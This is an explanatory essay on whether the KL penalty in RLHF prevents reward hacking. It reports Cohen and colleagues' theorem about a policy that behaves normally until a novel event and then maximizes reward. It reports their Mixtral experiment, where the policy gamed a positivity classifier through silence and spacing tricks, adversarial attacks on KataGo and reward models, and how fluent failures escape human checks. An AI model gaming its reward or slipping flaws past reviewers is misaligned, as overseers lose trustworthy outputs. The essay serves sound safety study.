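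Part of the argument follows from the definition of the KL divergence alone. Suppose people never answer a certain question with an insult, and the reference model does so once in 1,000 times. The people's divergence from the model is 0.001 nats, so by the usual measure the model imitates them very well. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. Reinforcement learning could then make the policy answer with an insult every time, which would raise its divergence from the model to 6.9 nats.

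Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves and gives more weight to hypotheses that a short program can express. One hypothesis is that the person will behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and will then do whatever maximizes reward. Past behavior is no evidence against this, so the imitator has to give it some probability, which halves with each extra bit of program it requires. A policy that acts on the hypothesis incurs a KL divergence of at most about 0.69 nats for each of those bits, however long it continues, because the imitator increasingly predicts the same behavior.

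More training data hardly changes this, because simple but unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

No one can build the ideal imitator, and the bound may be loose in practice. If the extra program took 500 bits, an invented figure, the bound would be about 350 nats, far more than the 10 nats of the 2019 sentiment task. On the other hand, the theorem limits divergence over a policy's whole lifetime, while in RLHF the allowance starts again with every text. According to the paper, current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely, so applying the theorem to real policies is an extrapolation.

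The researchers tested part of the reasoning on Mixtral, an open language model. A policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each student reply was. A constant penalty coefficient was hard to tune because once the policy found a strategy that earned enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. They therefore built a network whose divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

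With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the policy did the same only part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teacher better than the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

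Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy moved more than 10 nats from the behavior of people in the data while staying within 10 nats of the model. They did not measure this. Language models also tend to continue any repeated pattern, which might explain the silence without the broader theory. Another step in their argument is that behavior with nearly maximal reward tends to be simple, which they acknowledge they have not confirmed.

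When the conversations were longer but the total KL limit stayed the same, empty replies were about as common as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the limit allowed less divergence per token. Comparing nats per token, as with Gwern's tunes and OpenAI's continuations, can therefore make a policy seem more tightly constrained than it is.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. When the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, a policy is at least as close to the real person as it is to this imitator.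 But computing the imitator exactly is intractable, and the researchers know of no good approximation, so they could not test it.

### Improvements beyond the limit

A penalty strong enough to rule out a worthless text also rules out an excellent one that is equally improbable under the reference model and scores no higher. This follows from the formula, but whether it matters depends on how much the model can improve within the limit the penalty sets.

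For ordinary writing, relying on the penalty seems to concede a good deal, since one of Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote summaries that surpassed human-written ones at 18 nats from its reference model. A divergence that large is enough for a policy to regularly produce something the reference model produces once in 66 million attempts.

The limit matters more when the aim is to surpass anything people have done. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could hold back superhuman intelligence. They claim a route to "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe, but not to the best possible performance. MIRI likewise expects quantilizers to lose some of the benefits of unconventional strategies as they avoid the risks.

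Researchers can extend the policy's range by updating the reference model, as DeepSeek did, but this lets the policy find new exploits as well as new solutions. Taylor suggested a more selective approach, which requires a quantilizer to have a low impact only within a specified domain. For a language model, someone would have to specify in advance which unusual texts are harmless, which is close to the judgment the reward model was supposed to provide.

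### What if optimization becomes stronger?

The last of the four arguments starts from the reward model's remaining errors. Exploiting them can gain the policy more reward than the penalty subtracts if the penalty is weakened or the search finds a larger error, so the penalty's protection depends on limits to optimization.

The effect of β follows from the mathematics, and Stiennon and colleagues' experiments confirmed that quality eventually falls as the penalty weakens. There is also experimental evidence about search. Bukharin and colleagues' attacking policy found errors far more often than ordinary training did, but its reward was designed for finding errors. The claim that more capable policies will find as many errors in ordinary training is an extrapolation.

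*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes the extrapolation by treating the reward model as a component under attack. It rates the risk of exploitation in RLHF as high, because training rewards the policy for any text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. It rates the risk in imitation learning as low to medium, because a policy that only copies demonstrations gains nothing by exploiting such mistakes. The authors call these ratings subjective.

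Their main evidence that capability doesn't bring robustness comes from the board game Go. They trained a program to attack KataGo, which plays far better than any person, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. They warn that results in Go may not carry over to other settings. Their estimates, again subjective, are a 20% chance that the problem is solved before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it is solved later, and a 35% chance that it is never solved.

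One reply is that reward models improve too. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models tolerate more optimization, so their robustness might keep pace with the policy's capability. The dispute is then about which improves faster as models grow, and the essay recommends measuring this. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap will widen.

The essay also defends the penalty by analogy with computer security. Security engineers fix flaws, but they also restrict what each program is allowed to do so that a flaw causes less damage. Similarly, the essay describes RLHF with a KL penalty as a way for researchers to start from a model that imitates people and choose how much optimization to add. On that view, the penalty is a sensible precaution for a component that nobody expects to be flawless. Some flaws may also be tolerable, as in the essay's example of a self-driving car whose reward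 model can be tricked into making it circle a block but still heavily penalizes crashes.

### Would anyone notice?

A practical defense is that gibberish is easy to spot. If researchers weaken the penalty too far, they can notice by reading a few samples and then strengthen it again. Reading samples works well for failures like GPT-2's "easily easily easily". It would also have caught the sign-flip output of 2019, which was fluent but obviously unacceptable.

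Other fluent failures are harder to notice. Perez and colleagues' policy wrote many questions about being invisible. Each was reasonable by itself, and only a reader who saw many of them would have noticed the repetition. A reader has to solve Gao and colleagues' riddle to reject the fluent answer about a tornado. Labelers preferred the copied summaries from 2019, so asking them for more judgments would have reinforced the copying.

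The penalty deters gibberish far more strongly than fluent text that the reference model would readily write, such as the needless advice to seek therapy that Anthropic's policies gave. The failures that remain are therefore more likely to be fluent. Readable samples from a penalized run are weak evidence that the reward model is sound, because the penalty would keep the text readable even if the reward model were flawed.
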